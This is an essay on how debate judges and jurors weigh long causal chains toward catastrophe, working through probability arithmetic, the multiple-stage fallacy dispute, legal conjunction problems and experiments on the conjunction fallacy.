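4. Europe no longer needs Nabucco, a planned pipeline that would bring gas through Turkey.
5. Russia, which regards the Caspian region as its own sphere of influence, has no pipeline to fight over.
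6. America and Russia avoid a nuclear war that could destroy humanity.

Here the plan prevents the catastrophe, but the argument has the same structure as a disadvantage. Each step has to hold for the plan to have its promised effect, and there must already be a real danger of war over Nabucco, a pipeline that nobody ever built.

Mosley-Jensen voted for Northwestern but was outvoted. He called the evidence for each internal link excellent and gave Northwestern "a healthy risk" of stopping the war. With the existence of humanity at stake, he thought it would be a leap of faith to reject the plan because of Georgetown's general criticisms.

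Georgetown had argued that the world is too complex for forecasts in which one event sets off the next, and that leaders who think this way lash out and start wars. Ryan Galloway agreed, and thought the pipeline story rested on flawed logic however well Northwestern told it, because events have many causes and many results. Northwestern's final speaker had spent fifteen or twenty seconds explaining every link. Mosley-Jensen counted that explanation as support, but Jarrod Atchison went further than Galloway and thought Georgetown could have used it as evidence of false precision, to prove its own point.

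Yet Atchison also accepted an extinction claim from Georgetown. He reasoned that the world is dangerous, so "having the best predictions actually gives us the best chance to avoid extinction". He labelled this "try or die", a debaters' phrase for the argument that when disaster is coming anyway, any chance of preventing it is worth taking. The six-step argument ending in extinction therefore lost to a much shorter one, that bad forecasting leads to bad policy, which could kill everyone.

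The shorter route isn't obviously better supported. Mosley-Jensen went through each of Georgetown's cards and found no historical example of a war caused by linear planning. He also quoted the highlighted words, some of which are close to gibberish. The claim that linear thinking makes leaders lash out also assumes that one thing causes another. Galloway noticed this tension and wrote that Northwestern should have developed it earlier. A vague chain has an advantage because a judge can ask whether Russia would really fight over Nabucco, but has nothing comparable to check in "complexity helps us survive".

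Heidt also wrote the fourth published ballot, voting for Northwestern. He thought Georgetown was ahead on most of the argument, but he preferred a permutation, which combines the plan with the rival idea. One card persuaded him that game theory could make accurate forecasts about the Middle East while allowing for complexity. He wrote that he would have voted for Georgetown without that card.

Galloway addressed mini-max reasoning in his ballot. Northwestern had argued that even a 1% chance of preventing the war was sufficient. Galloway found this a close question but rejected the argument because he thought that accepting such claims would make decisions worse, including decisions about which risks to take seriously. That is a better answer than arguing over whether the figure is 1% or 0.1%, because if a way of reasoning makes leaders more likely to start wars, the number of lives at stake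 can't be a reason to adopt it.

When both sides argue that a catastrophe will follow, judges often ask whether each one would cause human extinction. In the 2019 National Debate Tournament final, the judge Gomez thought an unrestrained President Trump was certain to cause a conflict in the Middle East and a bioweapon attack that killed everyone was less likely, but he still voted on the bioweapon. Kentucky had read a report arguing that a nuclear war would not put enough soot into the atmosphere to cause a nuclear winter, so on Kentucky's account the war would kill many people but not everyone.

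Gomez recalled that Georgia answered the argument about nuclear winter in the last five seconds of a speech. According to Brovero, time ran out before Georgia reached it. Scientists had been arguing about nuclear winter since the 1980s, but both judges decided the question by what one debater said in the time allowed. Both then treated the bioweapon, but not nuclear war, as a cause of extinction.

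Morris had faced the same problem in 2009. He wrote that he spent most of his decision time on whether an extremely small risk of terrorism could outweigh a nuclear war that was 95% or 100% likely. He decided it on how Wake Forest had argued the debate, rather than by calculating expected harm. Wake Forest had asked the judges to put probability first, and it had let Kansas claim to solve terrorism, so on its own terms it could hardly win with the less probable disaster. His ballot suggests he would have found the choice much harder if Wake Forest had said from the start that magnitude matters more than probability.

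In the 2023 final, by contrast, an argument about extinction lost to one with far smaller stakes. Michigan's plan addressed the danger of nuclear war from artificial intelligence. Wake Forest hardly disputed it, but argued that the final should be about the debate community, which was driving out Black students and losing programmes, and asked the judges to honour what it called the Black Chorus. The National Debate Tournament's *2023 NDT Final Round Ballots* (2023) includes all five judges' explanations. Dallas Perkins, the dissenter, thought a judge could admire Wake Forest's message and still recommend "that we not let a bunch of computers kill us all".

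The majority's answer depended on fiat, the convention that everyone assumes the plan would be adopted. Wake Forest pointed out that a vote for Michigan wouldn't actually change nuclear policy, whereas a vote for Wake Forest in the final might help Black debaters. Once a judge stops assuming the plan would be adopted, the ballot has no chance of preventing a nuclear war, so the size of the war no longer matters. Malsin, one of the majority judges, wrote that Michigan would obviously have won if the only question had been whether the plan was a good idea.

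But the judges still reasoned about small risks in the familiar way, even though the subject had changed. Malsin doubted that a ballot could fix the community's problems, but still thought it hard to justify doing nothing about them. Another judge, Graziano, concluded that there was a "risk of a link" between ballots and the health of the community, and described his own thinking as "some sort of perverse try-or-die". Michigan had mostly played defence and had nothing to weigh against the benefit, so even a doubtful benefit was enough without an appeal to extinction.

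### Rounding up and rounding down

In his ballot for the 2009 National Debate Tournament final, Hays Watson wrote that the counterplan created a "100% risk" of nuclear war between Israel and Palestine. He saw no remaining risk of bioterrorism, since both the plan and the counterplan would end all terrorism. Watson was recording who had won each argument, and he probably did not believe either judgment as a forecast.

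As early as 1980, Allan Lichtman and Daniel Rohrer reported the debate scholar David Zarefsky's observation that judges tend to round probabilities to zero or one. Some judges defend this in principle. Tripp Rebrovick of Harvard wrote in his judging philosophy that there cannot be a "risk of a link", because there either is a link or there isn't. In his view, risk applies to events in the world, such as a war escalating, while arguments are either won or lost.

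The phrase "a 30% risk of a link" often confuses how likely an event is with how well someone argued for it. But a judge who marks each link as won ignores the doubt that remains. If each of four links has a 70% chance of following from the one before, a judge who accepts each as more likely than not will end up treating the chain as certain, when it would happen about one time in four.

Judges also commonly round small differences down to zero. In 2019 Brovero accepted Kentucky's argument that its counterplan didn't have to solve quite as much as the plan, and treated the difference as "negligible" because Georgia hadn't quantified it. Brovero therefore gave no weight to a small loss of effectiveness against the spread of nuclear weapons, but still considered a small chance of extinction from a bioweapon. It would be more consistent to count both or neither.

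In a 2011 post on The 3NR, a blog by debate coaches, the author complains that judges give far too much weight to the final step. He notes that the experts whom debaters quote seldom write that an economic decline will cause a war, only that it "could" or "may". He therefore starts by giving nearly every impact a chance of "at best, 1 in 4", whatever the debaters say about it.

The post works through the effect on a disadvantage. Suppose the affirmative cuts the chance of the link to 50%. If the judge assumes that the impact is certain to follow, the disadvantage still has a 50% chance of happening. If the impact follows only one time in four, the chance falls to one in eight:

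0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

One in four is a guess, and for many impacts it is much too high. America had eleven recessions between 1948 and 2009, and none led to a nuclear war. If each had carried a one-in-four chance of nuclear war, the probability of avoiding one all eleven times would have been about 4%. The post does say "at best", though, and setting a ceiling of one in four is better than starting from certainty, as some judges do.

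The author advises debaters to spend less time on impacts and more on the early links. A negative team may read ten disasters that all follow from an economic collapse. Answering them one at a time uses up the affirmative's speech time, and the negative can drop any that go badly and keep the rest. Showing that the plan wouldn't hurt the economy answers all ten. The early links are also closest to the topic the students are supposed to be learning about.

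A judge who commented on the post warned against answering a predicted environmental disaster only with cards that say the environment is resilient. A team that does this has in effect conceded every earlier step in the argument, and those steps then look so solid that the disaster seems more likely than it should. He thought even a fairly poor argument against a link was often worth more than good evidence against the impact.

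Other readers weren't persuaded. One argued that offence is still more effective than an attack on the link. If the affirmative shows only that its plan is less unpopular than the negative claims, the plan might still hurt the economy a little, whereas an argument that the plan helps the economy reverses the effect. Another gave the stock reply to any discounting of extinction, that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". The post's argument doesn't meet this objection, because an infinite harm multiplied by one in four is still infinite.

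The commenter who warned about the environment also said that in more than 90% of debates he feels he is comparing small risks. On panels, he often hears colleagues describe the risks in the same debate as very large or nearly certain. This is only one judge's impression, but it fits the published ballots. In 2015, five people heard the same speeches about NATO, and their estimates ranged from no link to a risk large enough to vote on.

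Carrie Crenshaw, a debate scholar and coach, claimed that judges expect a single link to a huge impact, which would leave little room for arguments with modest or complicated consequences. The finals support the part about huge impacts better than the part about a single link. Mosley-Jensen praised Northwestern for laying out a long series of links, and the judges in 2015 spent hours on the steps between state courts and NATO. In 2023, though, four judges voted for a team that had no extinction scenario. These were final rounds, with experienced judges and plenty of time. Crenshaw's claim may be truer of ordinary rounds, where judges have less time and write shorter ballots.

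### How far to trust the ballots

Few ballots have been published. The National Debate Tournament's index, *Judges Ballots*, lists fifteen finals, one for each year from 2000 to 2015 except 2004, and some judges' explanations are missing even for those years. The only judge who voted for Wake Forest in 2009 may have thought that a small risk of bioterrorism outweighed a nuclear war, but that judge's ballot is the one missing from that year.

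Both teams have also helped choose these judges. Repko pointed out in 2009 that if Kansas or Wake Forest had thought he disliked their work, they would have struck him long before, since "there's plenty of room on the card to get rid of the haters". The ballots therefore show how people who accept the customs of debate apply them, but they are weak evidence of how a diplomat or a jury would react to the pipeline story.

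The reasons judges write down may not be the real ones. Stannard, who voted with the majority in 2023, was unusually frank about this. He described in detail the arguments that Wake Forest had won, then said it would not be honest to present them as the whole story. The emotion and style of the speeches had moved him too, although he thought he would have followed the arguments if the two had favored different teams.

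While writing up his 2015 ballot, Herndon reread the cards and thought the risk from Michigan's disadvantage was larger than it had seemed when he voted. Repko described a technique borrowed from another judge, who would imagine explaining a decision for each side and then choose the explanation that was fairer or taught the debaters more. That may be a good way to run an educational activity, but it also means that a judge's explanation can be partly a lesson for the debaters, not just a record of what the judge found likely.

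Researchers have studied judges' writing more systematically. Cross and Matlon analysed judging philosophies in 1978, and Hollihan, Riley and Austin analysed ballots from two college debate circuits in 1983. Such studies can show how often judges mention probability, dropped arguments or the size of an impact, without relying on the most colourful ballots. They can't show how a vote would have gone if the chain had been shorter, because teams choose when to use long chains, and those that use them may differ from other teams in skill.

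No published experiment seems to have varied the length of a chain and counted the votes, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could record two versions of a debate, one in which the disadvantage reaches nuclear war in two steps and one in which it takes six, with the same speakers and equally good evidence for each step. They would show each version to a different group of experienced judges and ask them to vote and to estimate the probability of the war. A second pair of recordings could leave one link unanswered, to measure how much a dropped argument helps the side that made it. If the six-step version won just as often, that would be strong evidence that judges ignore how extra steps make the war less likely. If it won more often, the added detail would be making the war more convincing even as it made it less likely.

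## How to work out the probability of a whole chain

The judges in the published finals weighed chains of argument without multiplying anything. The multiplication takes a minute. It is harder to ask the right question about each link and to notice what the answer leaves out. A judge can do it in this order:

1. Write out every link.
2. Estimate each one, assuming that all the earlier events have happened.
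3. Multiply the estimates.
4. Ask how much difference the plan makes.
5. Look for causes that several links share.
6. Add other routes to the same outcome.
7. Report a range.

### Writing out the links and multiplying

Take the argument that a farm bill leads to nuclear war. In full, it might go like this:

1. The president is short of votes for a trade deal.
2. Congress rejects the deal.
3. The rival power that wanted the deal breaks off military contacts with America.
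4. The two countries' forces clash.
5. The clash grows into a war.
6. Somebody uses nuclear weapons.

Each line is an event that either happens or doesn't. "Tensions rise" is too vague, because tensions always rise a little and nobody could say afterwards whether they had risen enough to count.

Suppose a judge gives every link a probability of 0.6. That is far too generous to the last three, but equal numbers keep the arithmetic simple. The chain then has a probability of

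0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.047,

or about one in 21. The rule behind this, known as the chain rule, is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B),

and so on for as many events as there are. Every figure after the first is a conditional probability, so the fifth is the chance of a war once the deal has failed, the generals have stopped talking and the shooting has started.

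How finely to divide a story into links is partly a matter of taste, and the choice shouldn't affect the story's probability. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, make this point about lawsuits. Lawyers describe negligence as two, three or four separate things to prove, but the evidence is the same each time, so the probability that the defendant negligently hurt somebody must be the same too. The judge can use this to check the estimates. Links 4 and 5 together amount to "a clash that grows into a war", so the probability of that should be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If the judge would have put it at 0.1 when asked directly, at least one of the figures is wrong. Replacing 0.36 with 0.1 lowers the probability of the whole chain to 0.013.

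For a chain to be as likely as not, its links must have an average probability of about 0.84 if there are four of them, 0.89 if there are six and 0.93 if there are ten.

### What the plan adds

The figure of 0.047 is the probability of this route to war. It isn't the risk that the plan creates, because the president might be short of votes anyway. Suppose the judge looks at the first link again and decides that its probability is 0.50 without the farm bill and 0.55 with it. The other five links stay at 0.6:

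- with the plan, 0.55 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.043
- without the plan, 0.50 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.039

The plan adds about 0.004 to the risk, or one chance in 257. A judge who counted the full 0.047 against the plan would exaggerate its risk twelvefold. Debaters call this issue uniqueness and usually treat it as a yes-or-no question. When the answer is "partly", subtracting the risk that exists without the plan shows how much the plan adds.

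The plan may also affect a later link. If the farm bill made the rival depend on American grain, and so lowered the chance of a clash from 0.60 to just under 0.55, the two effects would cancel and the plan would not raise the probability of catastrophe.

### Causes that several links share

At the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of killing her two baby sons, a paediatrician put the chance of one crib death in such a family at one in 8,500. He squared that figure to get one in 73 million for two. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* explains that multiplying is legitimate only if the first death doesn't change the probability of the second. Crib deaths seem to run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or a shared home, so a family that has suffered one is more likely than others to suffer another.

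The links of a chain can share a cause in the same way. Imagine two possible worlds. In one, nationalist feeling is running high in both countries: Congress distrusts trade deals, the rival resents every slight, and no commander wants to back down. Each link there has a probability of 0.9. In the other world everybody is calmer, and each link has a probability of 0.3. The judge can't tell which world is the real one and thinks them equally likely, so any link considered by itself averages 0.6, as before. But the probability of the chain is now

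½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.27,

which is nearly six times 0.047.

The chain rule still holds, but the judge wrongly used 0.6 for every link, when it is right only for the first. Once the president is short of votes, the nationalist world becomes 75% likely, and the probability of the second link rises to 0.75. Each further event makes that world more likely, which raises the probability of the next link. The correct probabilities are 0.60, 0.75, 0.84, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90, and their product is 0.27. By the time the war has started, the judge should be more than 99% sure of living in the nationalist world.

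The plan also adds more risk. If the farm bill raises the probability of the first link by five percentage points, it now adds about 0.015 to the probability of nuclear war, instead of 0.004. This arithmetic supports Berube's exception for chains in which the people who could stop the escalation have the same blind spots.

Dependence can also put the true figure below 0.047, if the earlier events make the later ones less likely. For example, a clash might frighten both governments into caution, as the Cuban missile crisis did when it led Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline.

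A judge may have an estimate for each event by itself and no idea how the events are related. In that case, two limits still apply:

- The chain still can't be more probable than its least probable event.
- The chain can't be less probable than the sum of the separate probabilities minus one less than the number of events, or than zero if that comes out negative.

To find the lower limit, add up the probabilities that each event fails and subtract the total from 1. If the result is negative, the limit is 0. If six events each have a probability of 0.9, each fails with probability 0.1, so the probability that all six happen is at least 0.4. The chain's probability is between 0.4 and 0.9, and would be 0.53 if the events were independent. For six events at 0.6, the limits are 0 and 0.6. That range is almost useless, which is a good reason to ask for conditional probabilities from the start.

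### Other routes to the same outcome

The fourth link could happen without the first three, because the rival could break off military contacts for reasons unrelated to trade. China did so in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan.

The general rule for two routes is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The subtraction avoids counting the cases in which both happen twice. The first three links of the farm bill chain have a combined probability of 0.6³ = 0.216. Suppose a dispute over territory has an independent probability of 0.5 of ending the contacts. Then the contacts end with probability

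0.216 + 0.5 − 0.108 = 0.608.

If the last three links each stay at 0.6 whatever caused the break, the probability of nuclear war is 0.608 × 0.216 ≈ 0.13, nearly three times the figure for the farm bill chain.

But the plan now matters less, because half the time the territorial dispute would have ended the contacts anyway, whatever happened to the trade deal. The farm bill's contribution falls from 0.004 to 0.002. A negative team that reads many cards on how close the world is to war may be raising the probability of its impact while reducing the part the plan causes.

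Risk analysts call an argument conjunctive if every condition has to hold and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* cites Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument about power-seeking AI as a conjunctive example. It adds that real disasters usually involve a mixture, in which one condition is enough to cause the disaster alone and others are dangerous only together. The farm bill example is also a mixture.

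This is why a detailed story can be improbable even when its outcome is likely. If there are ten independent routes to a war, each with a probability of 0.047, the chance that at least one happens is 38%. Someone who predicted one of these routes would probably be wrong about the route but might still be right to worry about war. Showing that a story is far-fetched therefore doesn't show that its ending is. But it does answer a disadvantage, which has to connect the ending to the plan.

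Lists of routes are easy to abuse. If each of the ten routes has a probability of 0.01, the total is just under 10%, so slightly overestimating each one can make an unlikely war look like a serious prospect. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that people seldom calculate the total. Instead, they say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and let the listener assume the total is large.

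### Reporting a range

A little uncertainty about each link adds up to a lot of uncertainty about the whole chain. If the probability of each of the six links is between 0.5 and 0.7, the probability of the chain is between 0.016 and 0.12. It would be at one of those extremes only if the judge had erred in the same direction on every link. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but a judge who is too pessimistic about one link is probably too pessimistic about the others.

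An honest judge of the farm bill argument would say that the plan probably adds less than one percentage point to the risk of nuclear war, that it could add about one and a half if nationalism drives all six links, and that it may add nothing. The judge would also say which link they are least sure of, because more evidence would help most there. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) goes further and argues that where there is little empirical evidence, as with AI catastrophes, analysts needn't ask experts for probabilities at all and have other tools for expressing uncertainty. But a judge who has to choose a winner still needs some idea of the size of the risk, and a rough range provides that without false precision.

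### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying can also make a likely event look almost impossible. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The Alignment Forum's entry *multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages Silver said Trump had to survive, from a "free-for-all" through the Iowa and New Hampshire contests to an "endgame". Silver gave Trump at best an even chance at each stage, and six halves multiplied together come to a little under 2%.

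By March 2016 Trump had survived four of the six stages. At 50% each, the last two should have left him with a 25% chance, but prediction markets gave him 74%, and he won the nomination that summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, used the episode in a Facebook post to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. He conceded that a low forecast might have been reasonable in 2015, but objected to how Silver had reached it. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason like this make three mistakes.

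They estimate the later stages as if they were independent of the earlier ones. Silver had probably pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, when he should have pictured a Trump who had already won a string of primaries. Knowing the rule doesn't fully prevent this mistake, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one.

Forecasters also avoid extreme probabilities. To match the markets' 74%, a forecaster would have needed figures such as 90% for collecting the delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, which sound rash, especially to readers who have learned about overconfidence. But someone who never gives any stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage event more than about an 11% chance, however likely it is. A sceptic can lower that limit further by adding stages.

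They also leave out alternative routes, treating a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. Yudkowsky didn't think this had done much harm in Silver's case.

Yudkowsky advised giving up this style of reasoning altogether. Jeff Kaufman had the most reason to object, because Yudkowsky had called his estimate that cryonics was unlikely to work "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them.) In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. For example, his probability that the cryonics company would go bankrupt assumed that society hadn't already collapsed. He had also looked for other ways cryonics could work and found none with much chance. He wasn't looking for reasons to say no, since he wanted cryonics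 to work and had decided in advance how likely success would have to be for him to sign up.

He admitted that his first version had so many categories labelled "other" that unspecified problems alone gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later corrected this.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a better objection to Kaufman's estimate. On Kaufman's figures, a person had only about a 3% chance of being frozen, and kept frozen, without a mishap. If that happened, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also be much more likely to work out how to revive people. Adjusting some thirty estimates for possibilities like this is hard, even for somebody who knows to do it. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on LessWrong, likewise argues that people worry too much about missing routes and too little about how strongly the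 stages depend on one another. It also reports no good evidence that the method gives low answers in practice.

The evidence on the other side is thin too. Kaufman notes that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the share of customers who get through each step, and says this works much better than guessing the total. Another commenter, who had taken part in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, remembered the best forecasters splitting up questions like this all the time. Neither gives figures. Yudkowsky's evidence against them is one surprising nomination and one disputed estimate about frozen bodies. In experiments on compound events, people more often make the opposite error and overestimate the probability of a conjunction.

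So the three mistakes Yudkowsky describes are real, but his advice goes too far. A judge who refuses to split a chain can miss its weak links, and may give a vivid story far too high a probability. Kaufman defends splitting mainly because it forces people to think about each step. For example, a judge who writes down "the two countries' forces clash" has to wonder why they would.

It also matters who chose the stages. Silver and Kaufman were doubters listing obstacles, and they could have listed more. A debater's chain, by contrast, comes from the side that wants it to look likely, and that side has already committed to its steps. If the other team tries to split six links into twenty, the judge can merge some of them again and see whether the answer changes.

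### When each part of a case is probable and the whole is not

Lawyers have argued about the same arithmetic for decades. In most civil cases, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, which many lawyers read as a probability above 0.5. In 1977 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen pointed out that a claim with several elements can fail this test even when each element passes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives a version in which a plaintiff proves each of two independent elements to a probability of 0.7, but the probability that both are true is only 0.49. With three independent elements at 0.6, the probability of the whole claim falls to 0.216. The dispute is over whether the plaintiff should win in such cases.

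Cohen concluded that ordinary probability doesn't apply to legal proof. The law professor Kevin Clermont proposes a different logic, which resembles the debaters' proverb about the weakest link. Under it, a claim is as strong as its weakest element, so 0.6 and 0.7 combine to give 0.6. Schwartz and Sober object that Clermont's examples work only because he treats the stronger element as certain without saying so.

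Others keep the arithmetic and change what the jury compares. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, imagines a driver who may have been speeding and a neck injury that the crash may have caused. If the plaintiff proves each point to 0.6, the possible stories are:

| Story | Probability |
|---|---|
| He was speeding, and the crash caused the injury | 0.36 |
| He was speeding, but the injury was an old one | 0.24 |
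| He wasn't speeding, but the crash caused the injury | 0.24 |
| He wasn't speeding, and the injury was an old one | 0.16 |

The plaintiff's story is the most likely of the four, so Cheng would let the plaintiff win. But the driver isn't liable if any of the other three is true, and together they have a probability of 0.64. This problem gets worse with more elements. In a claim with six independent elements at 0.6, the plaintiff's full story would still be more likely than any one of the 63 alternatives, but it would be false 95% of the time.

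In *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, Ronald Allen and Alex Stein would have jurors choose the more plausible of the two sides' accounts instead of using numerical probabilities. They think this is closer to how people naturally reason, and it probably is, but a defendant doesn't need to offer an account. In Schwartz and Sober's example, a man blames his stroke on a cholesterol drug. The manufacturer offers no other cause and only attacks his experts' methods, and the jury may find for the manufacturer on that basis.

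Schwartz and Sober's own answer, which builds on work by Dale Nance, is the most convincing. They say that a claim fails if the probability of any element is below 0.5. Even if every element passes, the jury must still decide whether the whole claim is more likely than not. When they surveyed model jury instructions from 55 American jurisdictions, fewer than a quarter of those with civil instructions, and about a third of those with criminal ones, told jurors to find for the claimant once each element had passed. Some of the remaining jurisdictions use verdict forms that leave this unclear.

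They add that the probability of a whole claim is usually closer to the probabilities of its elements than textbook examples suggest, because proving one element of a real claim makes the others more likely. Suppose there is a 95% chance that a driver was at fault if he caused the injury. The plaintiff then needs to prove causation to only about 53% for the whole claim to pass 50%.

Debate judges who only decide which team won each link apply only the first half of this rule. After recording who won each link, they could also write on the ballot the probability that the whole chain happens and how much of that probability is due to the plan.

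## What experiments show about judging chains of events

Few people multiply the probabilities of the events in a story before they decide whether it is likely. In experiments, people who judge a chain of events by intuition usually give it too high a probability, and they err more often when one event seems to cause the next. Changing the wording of the question can remove most of these errors, at least in simple problems.

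Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, offered people pairs of gambles. One gamble depended on a single event and the other on a series of similar events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe three of the bets:

- Draw one marble from a bag that is half red, and win if it is red. The chance is 0.50.
- Draw seven times from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, and win if all seven are red. The chance is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.
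- Draw seven times from a bag that is 10% red, and win if at least one is red. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, most people preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row, with a 90% chance each time, to a bet on a single draw with a 50% chance of red. They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red in seven tries, with a 10% chance each time. The chances of winning these bets are about 48%, 50% and 52%, so people preferred the bets they were less likely to win. Bar-Hillel concluded that people's estimates for a compound event stay too close to the probability of its parts, which makes seven reds seem more likely than they are and one red in seven tries seem less likely.

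These chances are so close that a wrong choice makes little difference. In a debate, the same habit can do more damage by making a long chain of plausible links look likely and a danger that could arise in many unlikely ways look negligible.

### Finding the longer story likelier

People sometimes judge the chance that two events both happen to be higher than the chance that one of them does. This judgment, called the conjunction fallacy, is wrong whatever the true probabilities are, because whenever both events happen, each of them happens.

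The best-known example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The researchers told 142 Canadian undergraduates about Linda, a fictional woman who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When the researchers said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made this mistake.

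Knowing the subject didn't help people much in judging combinations of events. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank patients' possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had blood clots in her lungs, which often cause shortness of breath and very rarely cause partial paralysis. Across five problems like this, an average of 91% of the physicians judged the rare symptom together with a common one more likely than the rare symptom alone.

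The experiment closest to a debater's chain took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

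The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one was wrong. The 0.47% estimate was not necessarily too high, because no forecaster saw both versions, and the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route that the first group had overlooked. A debater can fairly claim that her chain also reminds a judge of an overlooked route, but she can't claim that the war is more likely by her route than by all routes together.

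People more often make the error of judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone when the events are causally connected. Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of 115 students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, 29% of another 90 students made the error. The probability of each event was the same in both versions, but age helps to explain a heart attack only in the same person. Debaters supply this kind of connection when they read a card for every link.

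### Why people make the error

Perhaps people understand the question differently from the experimenter. A student who sees "bank teller" listed beside "feminist bank teller" may take the shorter description to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that many people also take "probable" to mean something like "plausible", and "feminist bank teller" is the more plausible description of Linda.

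Tversky and Kahneman had tested for several misunderstandings. They asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken a symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no. They also invented a bet that used neither the word "probability" nor the word "and". It involved a die with four green faces and two red ones, and players won $25 if their chosen sequence came up within twenty rolls. The choices included these two:

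- red, green, red, red, red
- green, red, green, red, red, red

The longer sequence is the shorter one with a green added at the front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose the longer one. The extra green makes the sequence look more like what the die usually produces. A debater does the equivalent by adding a likely step to an unlikely story.

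The wording of the question affects how many people answer wrongly. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on, 56% chose wrongly, compared with 85% when the question was about probability. Misunderstanding the question probably accounts for part of the effect in the Linda problem and much less of it in the dice game.

Tversky and Kahneman propose that people answer an easier question than the one they are asked. When asked how probable something is, people judge how well it fits what they know, and feminism fits the description of Linda. When judging a cause and its effect together, they judge how strongly the cause would lead to the effect. An invasion of Poland would very likely have wrecked diplomatic relations, so the whole sequence feels likely even if the invasion itself is unlikely.

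Another possibility is that people average the probabilities of the events when they should multiply them. Nilsson, Winman and colleagues (2009), in *Linda is not a bearded lady*, propose a weighted average, in which some events can count more than others. An average falls between the lowest and highest figures, so it is higher than the probability of the least likely event. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015) connect this to a general tendency to add when making deliberate judgements, even where probability theory requires multiplying. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people make a similar mistake with "A or B", which they judge less likely than one of the two alone. The pattern of errors fitted averaging, and a misreading of "or" didn't explain it.

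A judge who averages the probabilities of a chain's links would find the chain more convincing after a debater added likely links, even though the additions make the whole chain less probable. Suppose a chain has three doubtful links, each with a probability of 0.4. Their product is 0.064 and their average is 0.4. If the debater adds three links at 0.9, the product falls to 0.047, but the average rises to 0.65.

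*Configurative Weighting as a Two-Plane Approximation of Bayesian Estimates*, by Sundh and Denrell, cites evidence that when people know the separate probabilities only roughly, a weighted average can follow the true joint probability more closely than the product does. But a method that ranks chains well can still overestimate the probability of every one, and a judge who will multiply that probability by eight billion deaths also needs the probability itself to be accurate.

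Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, think that people follow the rules of probability but have unreliable memories. In their model, someone estimates a probability by counting remembered examples and misreads each memory with a small probability, d. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

p + d − 2dp.

When the error rate d is 0.1, an event with a probability of 0.01 gets an average estimate of about 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.82. Random errors push estimates towards the middle. Someone recalling a rare event, for example, has few real examples to miss and many other memories to mistake for one.

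In two experiments, Costello and Watts asked people to estimate the probabilities of event A, of event B, of both, and of at least one. If you add the estimates for A and B and subtract the other two, the errors should cancel and leave zero. The averages came very close to zero, although the separate estimates were biased. It is hard to see why rough rules of thumb would produce that result.

The model also explains how multiplying can give too low a probability. If six links each have a true probability of 0.9, the chain has a probability of 0.53, but a judge who multiplied six noisy estimates of 0.82 would get 0.30. Yudkowsky makes this complaint about forecasters who avoid extreme figures. But a judge who estimated the whole chain without splitting it would judge a true probability of 0.01 to be 0.11.

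Noise can't easily explain the Linda result. If d is the same for every event, the average estimate for two events together can't exceed the average for either one. Random errors should then reverse the order for no more than about half of people, but 85% got it wrong. The model can explain this only if people are noisier about conjunctions than about single events. It also assumes that people have examples to remember, and nobody remembers a nuclear war between great powers.

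Tversky and Kahneman asked 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile that season was just over four minutes. Forty-eight percent thought he was more likely to run a fast second half and finish in under four minutes than to do either of those things. An average of two probabilities can't be higher than both, so averaging can't fully explain this result.

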